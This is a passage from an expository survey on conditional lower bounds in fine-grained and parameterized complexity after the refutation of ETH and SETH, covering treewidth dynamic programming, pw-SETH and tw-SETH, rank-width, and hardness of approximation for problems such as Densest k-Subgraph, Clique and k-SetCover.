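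For the first six problems in the table, there is little reason to take the additional risk of assuming Szeider's hypothesis. Without it, we only fail to rule out algorithms whose savings have no computable cutoff, which matters little in practice. The hypothesis is needed for the F(k)·n^(o(k)) bound for Clique and for the full bounds for Closest String and for Chromatic Number by vertex cover number. The original reductions to the last two problems can start from the permutation version of k×k Clique, so under the hypothesis both bounds keep the logarithm in the exponent.

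## Dynamic programming on graphs of small treewidth

On graphs of treewidth t, the best known algorithms for Chromatic Number have a running time whose exponent is of order t log t. Many other graph problems have algorithms that run in c^t·N^(O(1)) time, where N is the number of vertices and c is a small constant. SETH implied that several of these problems have no algorithm with a smaller base c. SETH is false, but weaker conjectures that the October algorithms leave open imply the same lower bounds.

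### How the algorithms work

Given a graph with a tree decomposition of width t, the algorithm for Independent Set works from the leaves of the tree to a root. For each bag and each independent subset S of the bag, it stores the size of the largest independent set among the vertices in that bag and the bags below it that contains S and no other vertex of the bag.

To find a largest independent set in the cycle a–b–c–d–a, the algorithm can use a decomposition with two bags, {a,b,c} and {a,c,d}. In the first bag, the empty set gets the value 0, each single vertex gets 1, and {a,c} gets 2. The other subsets are excluded because they contain an edge. All of b's neighbors are in this bag, so the algorithm can forget b. For each subset of {a,c}, it keeps the better of the results with and without b. The value of the empty set rises to 1, because b may be in the solution, and {a,c} still has 2.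 The algorithm then introduces d, which is adjacent to both a and c and so can be added only to the empty set, giving 2. The largest independent set therefore has two vertices.

Where two branches of the tree meet, the algorithm adds their values for the same S and subtracts the size of S, because both branches counted it. Each bag has at most 2^(t+1) entries, so the total time is 2^t·N^(O(1)).

Dominating Set needs three states per vertex: in the set, outside it with a neighbor in the set, or outside it with no neighbor in the set yet. On a path decomposition of width p, this gives a 3^p algorithm. Tree decompositions are harder, because a vertex may get its neighbor from either of two branches, and many pairs of table entries lead to the same result. The natural algorithm takes 9^t time on a tree decomposition of width t. Later work lowered this to 4^t, and van Rooij and coauthors reached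 3^t by counting solutions. For a vertex outside the set, they count the partial solutions in which it has no neighbor in the set and those in which it may or may not have one. When branches meet, they multiply each count across the branches, then subtract the first count from the second to get the number of solutions in which the vertex has a neighbor in the set.

### Packing variables into the width

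Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh (2010), in *Known Algorithms on Graphs of Bounded Treewidth are Probably Optimal*, proved that improving the base for any of six problems would refute SETH. The bases are 2 for Independent Set, Max Cut and Partition Into Triangles, 3 for Dominating Set and Odd Cycle Transversal, and q for coloring with q ≥ 3 colors. Max Cut asks for a division of the vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Odd Cycle Transversal asks for the fewest vertices to delete so that the rest can be colored with two colors.

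A reduction from satisfiability can rule out a (2−ε)^t algorithm for Independent Set only if it adds no more than about one to the treewidth for each variable. Lokshtanov and his coauthors turn a CNF formula with n variables and m clauses into a graph.

1. Each variable becomes a path of 2m vertices, two for each clause. An independent set contains at most half of them. Taking the odd positions means true, and taking the even positions means false.
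2. Each clause becomes a ladder with one rung per literal. Each rung forms a triangle with an extra vertex that represents the literal, and one side of the ladder has an additional vertex at each end. If the clause has c literals, with c even, an independent set can contain c + 2 of these vertices only if it includes a literal vertex. Otherwise it has to alternate between the two sides of the ladder, which blocks one of the end vertices.
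3. An edge joins each literal vertex to the vertex on the variable's path that would make the literal false. An independent set can then use the literal vertex only if the literal is true.
4. An independent set can still contain half of a path if it switches once from odd to even positions. The reduction therefore makes n + 1 copies of the whole construction and connects the copies of each path end to end. Each of the n long paths can switch at most once, so at least one copy contains no switch and gives a consistent assignment.

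A path decomposition can process this graph clause by clause. Each bag contains about one vertex from each long path and a few from the current ladder, so the pathwidth is at most n + 4. With 100 variables and 1,000 clauses, the paths have about 20 million vertices, but the width is at most 104. A (2−ε)^t algorithm for Independent Set would therefore solve the formula in (2−ε)^n time, up to a polynomial factor.

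For Dominating Set, the reduction has to fit the n variables into a width of only about n/log₂ 3, or 0.63n. It represents each group of variables by several paths, and the dominating set selects one of every three consecutive vertices on each path. Twelve paths give 3^12 = 531,441 patterns, which is enough for the 2^19 = 524,288 assignments to 19 variables, so these 19 variables add only 12 to the width. Larger groups come closer to the ratio 1/log₂ 3.

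Neither reduction requires short clauses or a sparse formula, because extra clauses make the graph longer without increasing its treewidth. The proofs therefore work under the weaker conjecture of Cygan and his coauthors that CNF-SAT with clauses of any width takes about 2^n time. *Tight Algorithms for Conservative Finite-Valued CSPs Parameterized by Treewidth* (Greilhuber, Marx and colleagues, 2026) calls this conjecture CNF-SETH and notes that it is still open. All six published lower bounds hold unchanged under CNF-SETH.

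### Why the October algorithms do not speed up dynamic programming

A formula that encodes Independent Set has at least one variable per vertex, so on an N-vertex graph the new algorithms have an exponent of order N log log N/√log N, whatever the treewidth. On a graph with a million vertices and treewidth 20, dynamic programming stores about two million values per bag, or roughly 2·10^12 in total. Even a 2^(N/1000) algorithm would take 2^1000 steps on the same graph.

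The new algorithms are faster only when the treewidth is a large enough fraction of N. Many of the running times that Gaspers derived from path decompositions of sparse graphs meet this condition, because the width can be about 0.14N. To improve dynamic programming in general, a satisfiability algorithm would have to save time relative to the width of the formula instead of its number of variables.

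ETH implied that Vertex Cover has no 2^(o(k)) algorithm for covers of size k and no 2^(o(t)) algorithm for graphs of treewidth t. The first bound is false, because one can shrink the graph to at most 2k vertices and then run the new algorithms. The second bound followed from ETH because t is smaller than N, so a 2^(o(t)) algorithm would also be a 2^(o(N)) algorithm. Now that 2^(o(N)) algorithms exist, this argument no longer proves the bound, but it doesn't produce a 2^(o(t)) algorithm either.

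Molter uses reductions by Bodlaender and coauthors to recover the treewidth bound, with an effective o(t), from the assumption FPT ≠ W[1]. The bound also follows from the reduction to Independent Set above. The binary CNF formula for a k-vertex clique in an n-vertex graph has k⌈log₂ n⌉ variables, and the reduction turns it into a graph of polynomial size and treewidth at most k⌈log₂ n⌉ + 4. An effective 2^(o(t)) algorithm for Independent Set would then put Clique in FPT by Molter's transfer method. The same holds for Vertex Cover, the complementary problem.

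So if FPT ≠ W[1], no polynomial-time procedure can shrink every Vertex Cover instance to O(t) vertices. If one existed, the October algorithms would run in 2^(o(t)) time on the smaller graph.

Molter lists the same effective bound for Odd Cycle Transversal, Feedback Vertex Set and q-Coloring. For Dominating Set, the bound also excludes running times with an extra factor f(b), where b is the allowed size of the dominating set and f is any computable function. But assuming FPT ≠ W[1] is not enough to separate 1.9^t from 2^t, so lower bounds with exact bases require a different assumption.

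### Two hypotheses about width

The primal graph of a formula has a vertex for each variable and an edge between any two variables that occur in the same clause. Given a width-w tree decomposition of this graph, dynamic programming solves 3-SAT in 2^w time, up to a polynomial factor. It goes through the bags and records which assignments to the current bag are still possible.

The hypothesis tw-SETH is that, given a tree decomposition of width w, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in (2−ε)^w time, up to a polynomial factor, for any ε > 0. The hypothesis pw-SETH is the same statement for path decompositions. Iwata and Yoshida proposed tw-SETH in 2015 and studied the pathwidth version under another name. They showed that refuting the pathwidth version is equivalent to simulating nondeterministic machines with k + O(log n) bits of memory in (2−ε)^k time, up to a polynomial factor. Lampis (2024), in *The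 Primal Pathwidth SETH*, introduced the name pw-SETH and connected the hypothesis to many more problems.

SETH implies CNF-SETH, which implies pw-SETH. For the second implication, take a CNF formula with n variables and split its long clauses with new variables. For example, (x₁ or x₂ or x₃ or x₄ or x₅) becomes (x₁ or x₂ or z₁), (¬z₁ or x₃ or z₂) and (¬z₂ or x₄ or x₅). This may add many variables, but each clause contains at most two new ones. We can therefore use a path decomposition in which every bag contains the n original variables and at most two new ones. Its width is at most n + 1, so an algorithm that refutes pw-SETH would solve the original formula in (2−ε)^n time, up to a polynomial factor, and refute CNF-SETH. pw-SETH implies tw-SETH because every path decomposition is also a tree decomposition.

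The same construction explains why refuting SETH does not refute either hypothesis. Splitting the clauses can add too many variables for the October algorithms, but it barely changes the width.

The table gives the weakest of the three premises from which Lokshtanov and his coauthors or Lampis derived each bound. It omits polynomial factors.

| Problem | Excluded time at treewidth t | Premise |
|---|---|---|
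| Independent Set | (2−ε)^t | tw-SETH |
| Max Cut | (2−ε)^t | tw-SETH |
| q-Coloring, q ≥ 3 | (q−ε)^t | tw-SETH |
| Dominating Set | (3−ε)^t | pw-SETH |
| Odd Cycle Transversal | (3−ε)^t | CNF-SETH |
| Partition Into Triangles | (2−ε)^t | CNF-SETH |

Lampis expects that most of the known reductions also work from tw-SETH.

The lower bounds for Independent Set, q-Coloring and Dominating Set parameterized by pathwidth p are equivalent to pw-SETH, so an algorithm that beats 3^p for Dominating Set would also give one that beats q^p for q-Coloring. SETH implied both bounds, but nobody knew whether breaking one would break the other. Lampis does not expect such an equivalence for Dominating Set parameterized by treewidth, because the best algorithm there relies on counting, and a faster algorithm for deciding satisfiability might not help.

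The hypothesis pw-SETH also gives more precise bounds than ETH did for some harder problems. ETH ruled out p^(o(p)) time for Chromatic Number at pathwidth p, while pw-SETH rules out p^((1−ε)p) time. For deleting the fewest vertices so that no cycle of length four remains, pw-SETH rules out (√2−ε)^(p²) time, which matches the running time of Lampis's algorithm.

Some of the equivalent problems do not involve graph width. In one of them, the task is to turn one independent set of k vertices into another by exchanging one vertex at a time, keeping the set independent throughout. If the sequence of exchanges must be short, pw-SETH rules out n^((1−ε)k) time for large k.

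Lampis had to design new reductions for several of these results. The old reductions for Chromatic Number started from the problem of finding a clique of k vertices. Fast matrix multiplication already solves that problem in much less than n^k time, so those reductions could not have shown that the simple algorithm's exponent is optimal.

### How much support the hypotheses have

Lampis also derived pw-SETH from two other conjectures. One is the k-Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, which is still open. The reduction uses k log₂ n variables to encode a choice of one vector from each of k lists. The resulting formula has pathwidth of about k log₂ n, so a (2−ε)^w algorithm would take n^((1−δ)k) time for some δ > 0.

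The other is the Set Cover Conjecture, which says roughly that covering n elements with as few sets as possible takes about 2^n time. Lampis's proof uses Subset Sum as an intermediate problem. A formula can record the running total after each number, and each total depends only on the previous one, so for a target T the pathwidth w is about log₂ T. A (2−ε)^w algorithm would therefore improve on the standard T-time dynamic program. Nobody has proved that either SETH or the Set Cover Conjecture implies the other, so the failure of SETH does not refute the Set Cover Conjecture.

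Support for tw-SETH also came from outside satisfiability, but that support is now less secure. k-SUM is the problem of deciding whether one integer can be chosen from each of k lists of n integers so that the sum is zero. The standard algorithm matches sums from two halves of the lists, as for Subset Sum, and takes about n^(⌈k/2⌉) time. *k-SUM Hardness Implies Treewidth-SETH* (Lampis, 2025) proved that if tw-SETH is false, then for some ε > 0 a randomized algorithm solves k-SUM in n^((1−ε)k/2) time for all sufficiently large k.

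The proof builds a formula of treewidth about (k/2)·log₂ n, half the number of bits needed to record all k choices. It replaces the integers with smaller hashed values so that running totals fit within this treewidth. Hashing can map a nonzero sum to zero, and the formula uses the branches of the tree decomposition to check for such errors. A path decomposition has no branches, so the result does not extend to pw-SETH.

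*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted the conjecture that 3-SUM takes about n² time, using an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude discovered. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, November 2026) refuted the corresponding k-SUM conjecture for every odd k.

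Lampis's theorem survives because it needs only the weaker assumption that k-SUM takes about n^(k/2) time. For k = 5, this bound is n^2.5, lower than the n³ in the refuted conjecture. Lampis updated the paper to explain this and reported that Alman and Vassilevska Williams consider an algorithm faster than n² for 4-SUM still out of reach. Greilhuber and colleagues likewise find that the new algorithms do not refute the weaker assumption.

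The strongest remaining evidence for both hypotheses is that researchers have long tried to improve these dynamic programs without success. In 2010, Lokshtanov and colleagues knew of no natural graph problem for which anyone had beaten the straightforward algorithm on graphs of small pathwidth. The equivalences strengthen this evidence because they connect failures on many problems. But SNP connected failures in the same way for ETH, and ETH was still refuted. With pw-SETH, too, a better algorithm for any one of the equivalent problems would refute the lower bounds for all of them.

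### A theorem for a whole family of problems

In November 2026, Greilhuber and colleagues used these hypotheses to determine the best possible base for a large family of problems. In these problems, each variable takes a value from a fixed finite set D, and each constraint assigns a cost to the values of a few variables. The goal is to minimize the total cost. The cost functions come from a fixed list Γ and have only finite values, but an instance may also restrict any variable to any subset of D.

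The standard dynamic program takes |D|^t time, where |D| is the number of values and t is the treewidth of the primal graph. The theorem replaces |D| with a constant c_Γ that can be smaller. This constant is the size of the largest subset S of D on which one can build a "disequality" function from Γ, which equals 1 if two variables have the same value and 0 if they differ. Building a function from Γ means adding up weighted constraints and minimizing over any extra variables, and the result only has to match the function up to an additive constant.

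Greilhuber and colleagues prove that the problem can be solved in (c_Γ)^t time, up to a polynomial factor. If c_Γ ≥ 2, no algorithm runs in (c_Γ−ε)^t time for any ε > 0 under tw-SETH. The same lower bound holds for pathwidth under pw-SETH.

The lower bound is the easy part. If S has q ≥ 3 values, placing a disequality constraint on every edge of a graph gives q-Coloring, and if S has two values, it gives Max Cut. The algorithm needs more work, because it has to remove values that a variable never needs. In one of the paper's examples, D is {a, b, c} and the only cost function, apart from the restrictions, is this one:

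| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| c | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each of a and c is sometimes worse than b. For example, next to a variable with value c, b has cost 1 and a has cost 2. But in every column, the cost of b is at least the average of the costs of a and c. So for any setting of the other variables, at least one of a and c is no worse than b overall. The algorithm can therefore remove b from any variable that may take all three values, which lowers the base from 3 to 2.

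Whether a value is unnecessary can depend on the variable and on the rest of the instance. Finding all unnecessary values is NP-hard, so the algorithm uses a linear program to find enough of them to reach the base c_Γ. According to the paper, its main result came from conversations with AI tools.

### Rank-width

Treewidth is of little use on dense graphs, since a clique of N vertices has treewidth N − 1. Rank-width can be small even when a graph has many edges. Its simplest version, linear rank-width, uses a linear order of the vertices. Each point in the order defines a matrix with a row for every earlier vertex and a column for every later one. An entry is 1 if the two vertices are adjacent and 0 otherwise. The linear rank-width is the smallest r for which some order keeps the rank of all these matrices, calculated modulo 2, at or below r. Rank-width arranges the vertices in a tree instead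 and is never larger than linear rank-width. For a clique with at least two vertices, every entry is 1, so both widths are 1.

A dynamic program for Independent Set must store which later vertices have a neighbor among the chosen ones. This set of later vertices depends only on the span of the chosen vertices' rows. A matrix of rank r has at most 2^(O(r²)) such spans, so the algorithm runs in 2^(O(r²)) time, up to a polynomial factor.

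Bergougnoux, Korhonen and Nederlof proved in 2023 that ETH rules out 2^(o(r²)) time. Their reduction turns a 3-CNF formula of size s into a graph of linear rank-width O(√s). Brunner and colleagues explain that the reduction takes 2^(O(√s)) time because it gives the vertices weights of up to 2^(O(√s)) and then replaces each vertex with as many copies as its weight. The exponent transfer theorem allows this running time, and the blowup exponent is 1/2, so SH rules out 2^(O(r^(2−ε))) time for every ε > 0.

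Assuming FPT ≠ W[1], Molter proves a sharper bound that rules out 2^(o(r²)) time for an effective o(r²). Molter reduces from the CNF formula for Clique and bounds the linear rank-width by ordering the vertices clause by clause. The October algorithms do not beat any of these bounds, since a graph of rank-width r can have far more than r² vertices.

### Computing the treewidth

Finding a tree decomposition of minimum width is NP-hard. Bonnet proved in 2026 that, under ETH, no algorithm computes the treewidth of an N-vertex graph in 2^(o(N)) time. Bonnet's reduction enlarges a 3-CNF formula by a constant factor, so Brunner and colleagues conclude that SH rules out 2^(O(N^(1−ε))) time.

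The October algorithms do not immediately refute the older bound. One can describe treewidth by an order for eliminating the vertices, but recording an order takes about N log N bits, as with Traveling Salesman. A 2^(o(N)) algorithm would need a more compact formula or a different approach. This does not affect the lower bounds for dynamic programming, because their reductions construct a decomposition along with the graph.

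## Hardness of approximation

A lower bound for finding the smallest vertex cover does not rule out a fast algorithm that finds a nearly smallest one. An algorithm is an r-approximation if its solution is always within a factor r of the best possible. For some problems, P ≠ NP alone rules out good approximations in polynomial time. For example, approximating the largest clique of an n-vertex graph within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard (recalled in Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Hardness of Approximating k-Clique under ETH*). The refutation does not affect such results, but it does affect the many problems whose approximation has not been proved NP-hard, and results that rule out approximation even in more than polynomial time.

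### Gap reductions and Gap-ETH

An ordinary reduction is usually not enough to rule out approximation. The textbook reduction from 3-SAT to Independent Set produces a graph whose largest independent set has size equal to the maximum number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. If the formula is unsatisfiable but some assignment satisfies all but one of its m clauses, that size is m − 1 instead of m, and an approximation algorithm may not distinguish the two cases.

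For a maximization problem, a gap reduction turns satisfiable formulas into instances with an optimum of at least A and unsatisfiable formulas into instances with an optimum of at most B, where B < A. An r-approximation algorithm with r < A/B can then decide satisfiability.

The gap version of 3-SAT is the problem of distinguishing satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a fraction ρ of the clauses. The textbook reduction maps a formula with m clauses to a graph whose largest independent set has size m in the first case and at most (1−ρ)m in the second. Gap-ETH is the conjecture that, for some constants ρ, δ > 0, no algorithm solves the gap version in 2^(δn) time. Any algorithm for 3-SAT also solves the gap version, so Gap-ETH implies ETH, and the refutation of ETH refutes Gap-ETH too. Nobody had proved the reverse implication, so researchers treated Gap-ETH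 as a stronger assumption.

The new algorithms approximate Max-3-SAT well in 2^(o(n)) time. They solve it exactly for formulas with O(n) clauses. For a formula with more clauses, we can pick n/ε² of them at random and solve that sample. For any one assignment, the fraction of satisfied clauses in the sample differs from the true fraction by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2n). There are 2^n assignments, so with high probability the sample is accurate for all of them.

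### Max-3-SAT under SH

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, from the 1990s, gives a polynomial-time gap reduction from 3-SAT to itself. An assignment to the new formula serves as a proof that the original formula is satisfiable, and each clause is a test that reads three bits of that proof. If the original formula is unsatisfiable, a randomly chosen test fails with probability at least a constant ρ > 0.

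The lower bounds on running time depend on the size of the formula that the PCP theorem's reduction produces. In 2007 Irit Dinur found a version of the reduction that turns m clauses into O(m log^c m) clauses for a constant c. Under ETH, this gave a lower bound of 2^(Ω(m/log^c m)) for the gap version of 3-SAT, which fell short of Gap-ETH by a polylogarithmic factor in the exponent.

Under SH, the polylogarithmic factor in Dinur's reduction makes no difference. Suppose an algorithm solves the gap version with M clauses in 2^(M^0.99) time. The reduction turns a formula of size s into one with M = O(s log^c s) clauses, and M^0.99 is smaller than s^0.995 for large s. The algorithm would therefore solve 3-SAT in 2^(s^0.995) time, which SH rules out. Brunner and colleagues state the general result that, under SH, no algorithm solves the gap version with m clauses in O(2^(m^(1−ε))) time for any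 constant ε > 0, so Max-3-SAT has no r-approximation in that time for any r < 1/(1−ρ).

This is the same bound that SH gives for solving 3-SAT exactly. The gap version of SH follows from SH, whereas the gap version of ETH was a separate conjecture.

The Euclidean Steiner tree problem is to connect n points in d-dimensional space by a shortest network, which may have extra junctions anywhere. For fixed d, a known algorithm finds a network within a factor of 1 + ε of the shortest length in 2^(O(1/ε^(d−1)))·n log n time. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (Bartlmae, 2026) gives a matching lower bound under Weak ETH. Bartlmae had almost finished deriving the bound from Gap-ETH when OpenAI and Anthropic announced their results, and then replaced the premise.

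Bartlmae's reduction goes through a matching problem with three groups of r elements and a list of triples, each with one element from every group. Under Weak ETH, distinguishing r disjoint triples from at most (1−δ)r takes more than 2^(O(r^γ)) time for every γ < 1. The reduction represents each element as a long "cable" that the network must connect to a central cable. Connecting three cables separately adds 3 × 4/3 = 4 to the objective value, while connecting them together at a triple adds √2 + √6, or about 3.86. Each missing triple therefore increases the objective value by about 0.14, so the total difference is proportional to r.

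The final instance replaces the cables with closely spaced points, so the cables' length counts toward the length of the network. As in the reduction to Euclidean Traveling Salesman, routing about r connections through d-dimensional space requires a total length of about r^(d/(d−1)). The difference is then a fraction ε ≈ 1/r^(1/(d−1)) of the total, so r is about 1/ε^(d−1). Weak ETH therefore excludes 2^(O(1/ε^(γ(d−1)))) time, up to a polynomial in n, for every γ < 1. In three dimensions, the known running time has an exponent of order 1/ε², and Weak ETH excludes an exponent of 1/ε^1.99. Gap-ETH would have excluded every exponent in o(1/ε²).

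### Densest k-Subgraph

In Densest k-Subgraph, the goal is to choose k vertices of a graph with as many edges among them as possible. The density of the chosen set is the fraction of its vertex pairs that are joined by edges, so a clique has density 1. On graphs with N vertices, the best known polynomial-time algorithm guarantees only an approximation factor of about N^(1/4), but nobody has proved that approximating the problem within even a constant factor is NP-hard.

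Manurangsi (2016) showed in *Almost-Polynomial Ratio ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* that, under ETH, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates Densest k-Subgraph within a factor of N^(1/(log log N)^c) for some constant c > 0, even if the graph contains a k-clique. The October 2026 revision assumes Weak ETH and rules out a factor of 2^((log N)^(1−ε)) for every constant ε > 0. The revised result also follows from SH, by the equivalence of Brunner and colleagues.

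The old ratio is 2^(log N/(log log N)^c). The new ratio's exponent is log N divided by a power of log N instead of a power of log log N. For large enough N, the new ratio is therefore smaller, but it still exceeds every fixed power of log N. Neither premise could have given a ratio that is a fixed power of N, because an algorithm by Feige and Seltser achieves a factor of N^ε in N^(O(1/ε)) time when the graph contains a k-clique.

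Both versions of the proof build the same graph from a formula that Dinur's theorem produces. The formula has n variables, each occurring in a bounded number of clauses. For a chosen number ℓ, there are k sets of ℓ variables, and the graph has a vertex for every assignment to each set. Two vertices are adjacent if they agree on the variables they share and do not together violate a clause. With n = 4 and ℓ = 2, there are six sets with four assignments each, so k = 6 and the graph has 24 vertices. A satisfying assignment gives one vertex for each set, and these k vertices form a clique.

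If every assignment violates a fraction ρ of the clauses, any k vertices have density at most 2^(−δℓ⁴/n³) for some constant δ > 0. Manurangsi proves this by counting bicliques, pairs of vertex groups with every possible edge between them. Dense graphs contain many bicliques, so it is enough to show that this graph has few.

In the main case of the proof, the two sides of a biclique agree on the values of almost all the variables, and these values violate on the order of n clauses. No vertex can then contain two variables from a violated clause, because some vertex on the other side contains the third, and the two vertices would not be adjacent. This forbids on the order of n of the roughly n²/2 pairs of variables. A set of ℓ variables contains about ℓ²/2 pairs, so a random set contains on the order of ℓ²/n forbidden ones. As in the birthday paradox, a random set is unlikely to avoid them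 all once ℓ is much larger than √n. Only a 2^(−Ω(ℓ²/n)) fraction of the sets avoid every forbidden pair, which limits the number of bicliques.

The revision changes ℓ. Since log N is about ℓ log n, a larger ℓ makes the reduction slower but widens the gap. The original proof used ℓ = m/log² m, where m is the number of clauses before Dinur's reduction. A polynomial-time algorithm for the graph problem would then have solved 3-SAT in 2^(O(m/log m)) time, which ETH excluded but SH allows. Manurangsi now uses ℓ = n^(1−γ) with γ = ε/5.

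1. Up to logarithmic factors, log N is n^(1−γ). A polynomial-time algorithm for the graph problem would solve 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−γ+o(1))) time, which SH excludes.
2. The exponent in the density bound is of order ℓ⁴/n³ = n^(1−4γ).
3. For ε = 0.1, γ is 0.02, so log N is about n^0.98 and the gap is about 2^(n^0.92). The theorem needs a gap of only 2^((log N)^0.9), which is about 2^(n^0.882).

The old bound is now unsupported, but it has not been refuted. The original proof shows that a polynomial-time algorithm achieving the old ratio would solve 3-SAT faster than the algorithms from October, which run in 2^(O(m/√log m)) time. Li's hypothesis, which allows CNF-SAT algorithms to save at most a power of log L in the exponent, would restore the bound in its original form, because dividing ℓ by a larger power of log m makes the reduction fast enough and only increases the constant c in the ratio.

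The bounds carry over to several other problems, including Steiner k-Forest, where the goal is to find a minimum-weight subgraph that connects at least k of the given pairs of vertices. The reductions from Densest k-Subgraph change the ratio by at most a fixed power, so under SH the bounds still hold with a slightly different ε.

### Quasi-polynomial lower bounds

If the graph contains a k-clique, Feige and Seltser's algorithm finds a k-vertex subgraph of density 1 − ε in N^(O(log N/ε)) time. *ETH Hardness for Densest-k-Subgraph with Perfect Completeness* (2015), by Braverman and coauthors, showed that this running time is essentially optimal under ETH, because for some constant ε > 0 a (1+ε)-approximation would require N^(log N) time, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

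The reduction uses a birthday argument that Aaronson, Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz popularized in 2014. Two random sets of about √n variables are likely to contain variables from a common constraint, so comparing partial assignments of that size is enough to test the formula. The resulting graph has N = 2^(√n) vertices, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so n is about (log N)².

Now suppose that an algorithm solves the graph problem in N^((log N)^(1−δ)) time for a constant δ > 0. Up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, its running time is

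N^((log N)^(1−δ)) = 2^((log N)^(2−δ)) = 2^(n^(1−δ/2)).

SH rules out such an algorithm for 3-SAT. With δ = 0.1, for example, 2^((log N)^1.9) becomes 2^(n^0.95). This argument applies the exponent transfer theorem with log N as the parameter and a blowup exponent of 1/2. Under SH, the exponent in the running time must therefore grow almost as fast as (log N)², but a running time of N^(log N/log log N) is still possible.

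This reduction would also remain useful if a later algorithm refuted SH. Manurangsi points out that it rules out a polynomial-time (1+ε)-approximation as long as 3-SAT takes more than about 2^(√m) time. The graph with the larger gap gives a useful density bound only if ℓ is at least of order n^(3/4), so a hardness result based on it requires 3-SAT to take more than about 2^(m^(3/4)) time.

### Approximating Clique in FPT time

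Suppose a graph contains a k-clique. An FPT algorithm may not be able to find it, but it might find a clique of k/2 vertices. The NP-hardness results do not rule this out, because an FPT algorithm is allowed to take time exponential in k.

In 2017 Chalermsook and coauthors proved that, under Gap-ETH, no FPT algorithm can guarantee a clique whose size grows with k. Researchers then tried to prove similar results from assumptions without a built-in gap. In 2021 Bingkai Lin ruled out constant-factor approximation under FPT ≠ W[1]. Karthik and Khot, and later Chen and coauthors, extended this to every factor k^(o(1)). *Parameterized Approximation of Rectangle Stabbing* (2026) uses this stronger result to prove hardness for a geometric problem. Assuming ETH gave hardness for larger factors and more precise running-time bounds. *Almost Optimal Time Lower Bound for Approximating Parameterized Clique,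 CSP, and More* (Guruswami, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that, under ETH, finding a clique of size k/2 in a graph that contains a k-clique takes n^(k^(1−o(1))) time.

| Excluded, for graphs that contain a k-clique | Premise | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| FPT algorithm that finds k/c vertices, for any constant c | FPT ≠ W[1] | unaffected |
| FPT algorithm that finds k/k^(o(1)) vertices | FPT ≠ W[1] | unaffected |
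| FPT algorithm that finds k/g(k) vertices, for a certain g(k) = k^(1−o(1)) | ETH | unsupported |
| Finding k/2 vertices faster than n^(k^(1−o(1))) | ETH | unsupported |
| FPT algorithm that finds a clique whose size grows with k | Gap-ETH | unsupported |

FPT ≠ W[1] is not known to rule out a fixed-parameter algorithm that finds a clique of k^0.9 vertices in a graph containing a k-clique, which would be an approximation within a factor of k^0.1.

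Szeider's k×k Clique Hypothesis restores some of the lost running-time bounds. Lin and colleagues reduce exact k-Clique to its gap version by writing the chosen vertices as vectors and encoding them with an error-correcting code, so that a single bad choice causes errors in a constant fraction of the tests. The new clique size is k′ = k^(O(log log k)). Under the hypothesis, exact Clique has no f(k)·n^(o(k)) algorithm, so a constant-factor approximation takes n^(k^(Ω(1/log log k))) time. This bound is weaker than the one in the table. It also requires a version of the hypothesis that covers randomized algorithms, because the reduction picks random matrices.

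### The Parameterized Inapproximability Hypothesis

In a constraint satisfaction problem (CSP), each of k variables takes one of n values, and each constraint restricts which values a pair of variables can take together. Clique has this form, with a variable for each vertex of the clique and constraints requiring every two chosen vertices to be adjacent. The Parameterized Inapproximability Hypothesis (PIH) is the conjecture that, for some constant ε > 0, no FPT algorithm with parameter k can distinguish satisfiable CSPs from those in which every assignment violates at least a fraction ε of the constraints.

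The Parameterized Inapproximability Hypothesis (PIH) plays the role in parameterized complexity that the PCP theorem plays for polynomial-time algorithms, but it is unproved. *A Survey on Approximation in Parameterized Complexity* (2020) compared the situation to the years before the PCP theorem. Gap-ETH was known to imply PIH, but *A Survey on Parameterized Inapproximability* (2021) still listed a proof from ETH as an open problem. *Parameterized Inapproximability Hypothesis under ETH* (Guruswami, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gave such a proof. ETH and Gap-ETH are now both known to be false, so PIH again has no proof from any standard assumption, although the new algorithms do not refute it.

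Replacing ETH with SH does not repair the proof. The reduction splits a formula's n Boolean variables into k groups and turns each group into one CSP variable, whose values are the assignments to that group. An FPT algorithm for the gap problem would then solve 3-SAT in 2^(O(n/k)) time, up to a factor that depends only on k. ETH ruled this out for large k, but the October algorithms achieve it for every fixed k. To contradict SH, k would have to grow as a power of n, and the factor that depends on k could then be far larger than 2^n.

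Proving PIH from FPT ≠ W[1] would make it independent of satisfiability algorithms. *On Average Baby PIH and Its Applications* (Liu, Chen and colleagues) calls this a major open problem. *Baby PIH* (Guruswami, Ren and Sandeep, 2023) proved a weaker statement that the refutation does not affect. In this version, an assignment may give each variable r values, and a constraint counts as satisfied if any of the r² combinations satisfies it. For every constant r, it is W[1]-hard to distinguish satisfiable CSPs from those that no such assignment satisfies. This does not imply PIH, because an assignment that fails may still satisfy all but one constraint.

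Some tight results therefore still depend on PIH. In k-Max-Coverage, the goal is to choose k sets that cover as many elements as possible, and a greedy algorithm covers at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the maximum. *On Equivalence of Parameterized Inapproximability of k-Median, k-Max-Coverage, and 2-CSP* explains that this factor is optimal for FPT algorithms if the gap problem is W[1]-hard, which is a stronger form of PIH. The proof from ETH never established this form because it did not reduce Clique to the gap problem.

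### A bound for Set Cover that avoids PIH

In k-SetCover, the goal is to cover all elements with as few of n given sets as possible, and the parameter k is the size of the smallest cover. The greedy algorithm gives an O(log n)-approximation. *Almost Optimal FPT Inapproximability for k-SetCover* (Guruswami and Ren, 2026) proves that no FPT algorithm achieves a factor of about log n/log log n, assuming FPT ≠ W[1]. GPT-6 Astra found the proof, which uses neither the Parameterized Inapproximability Hypothesis (PIH) nor the PCP theorem.

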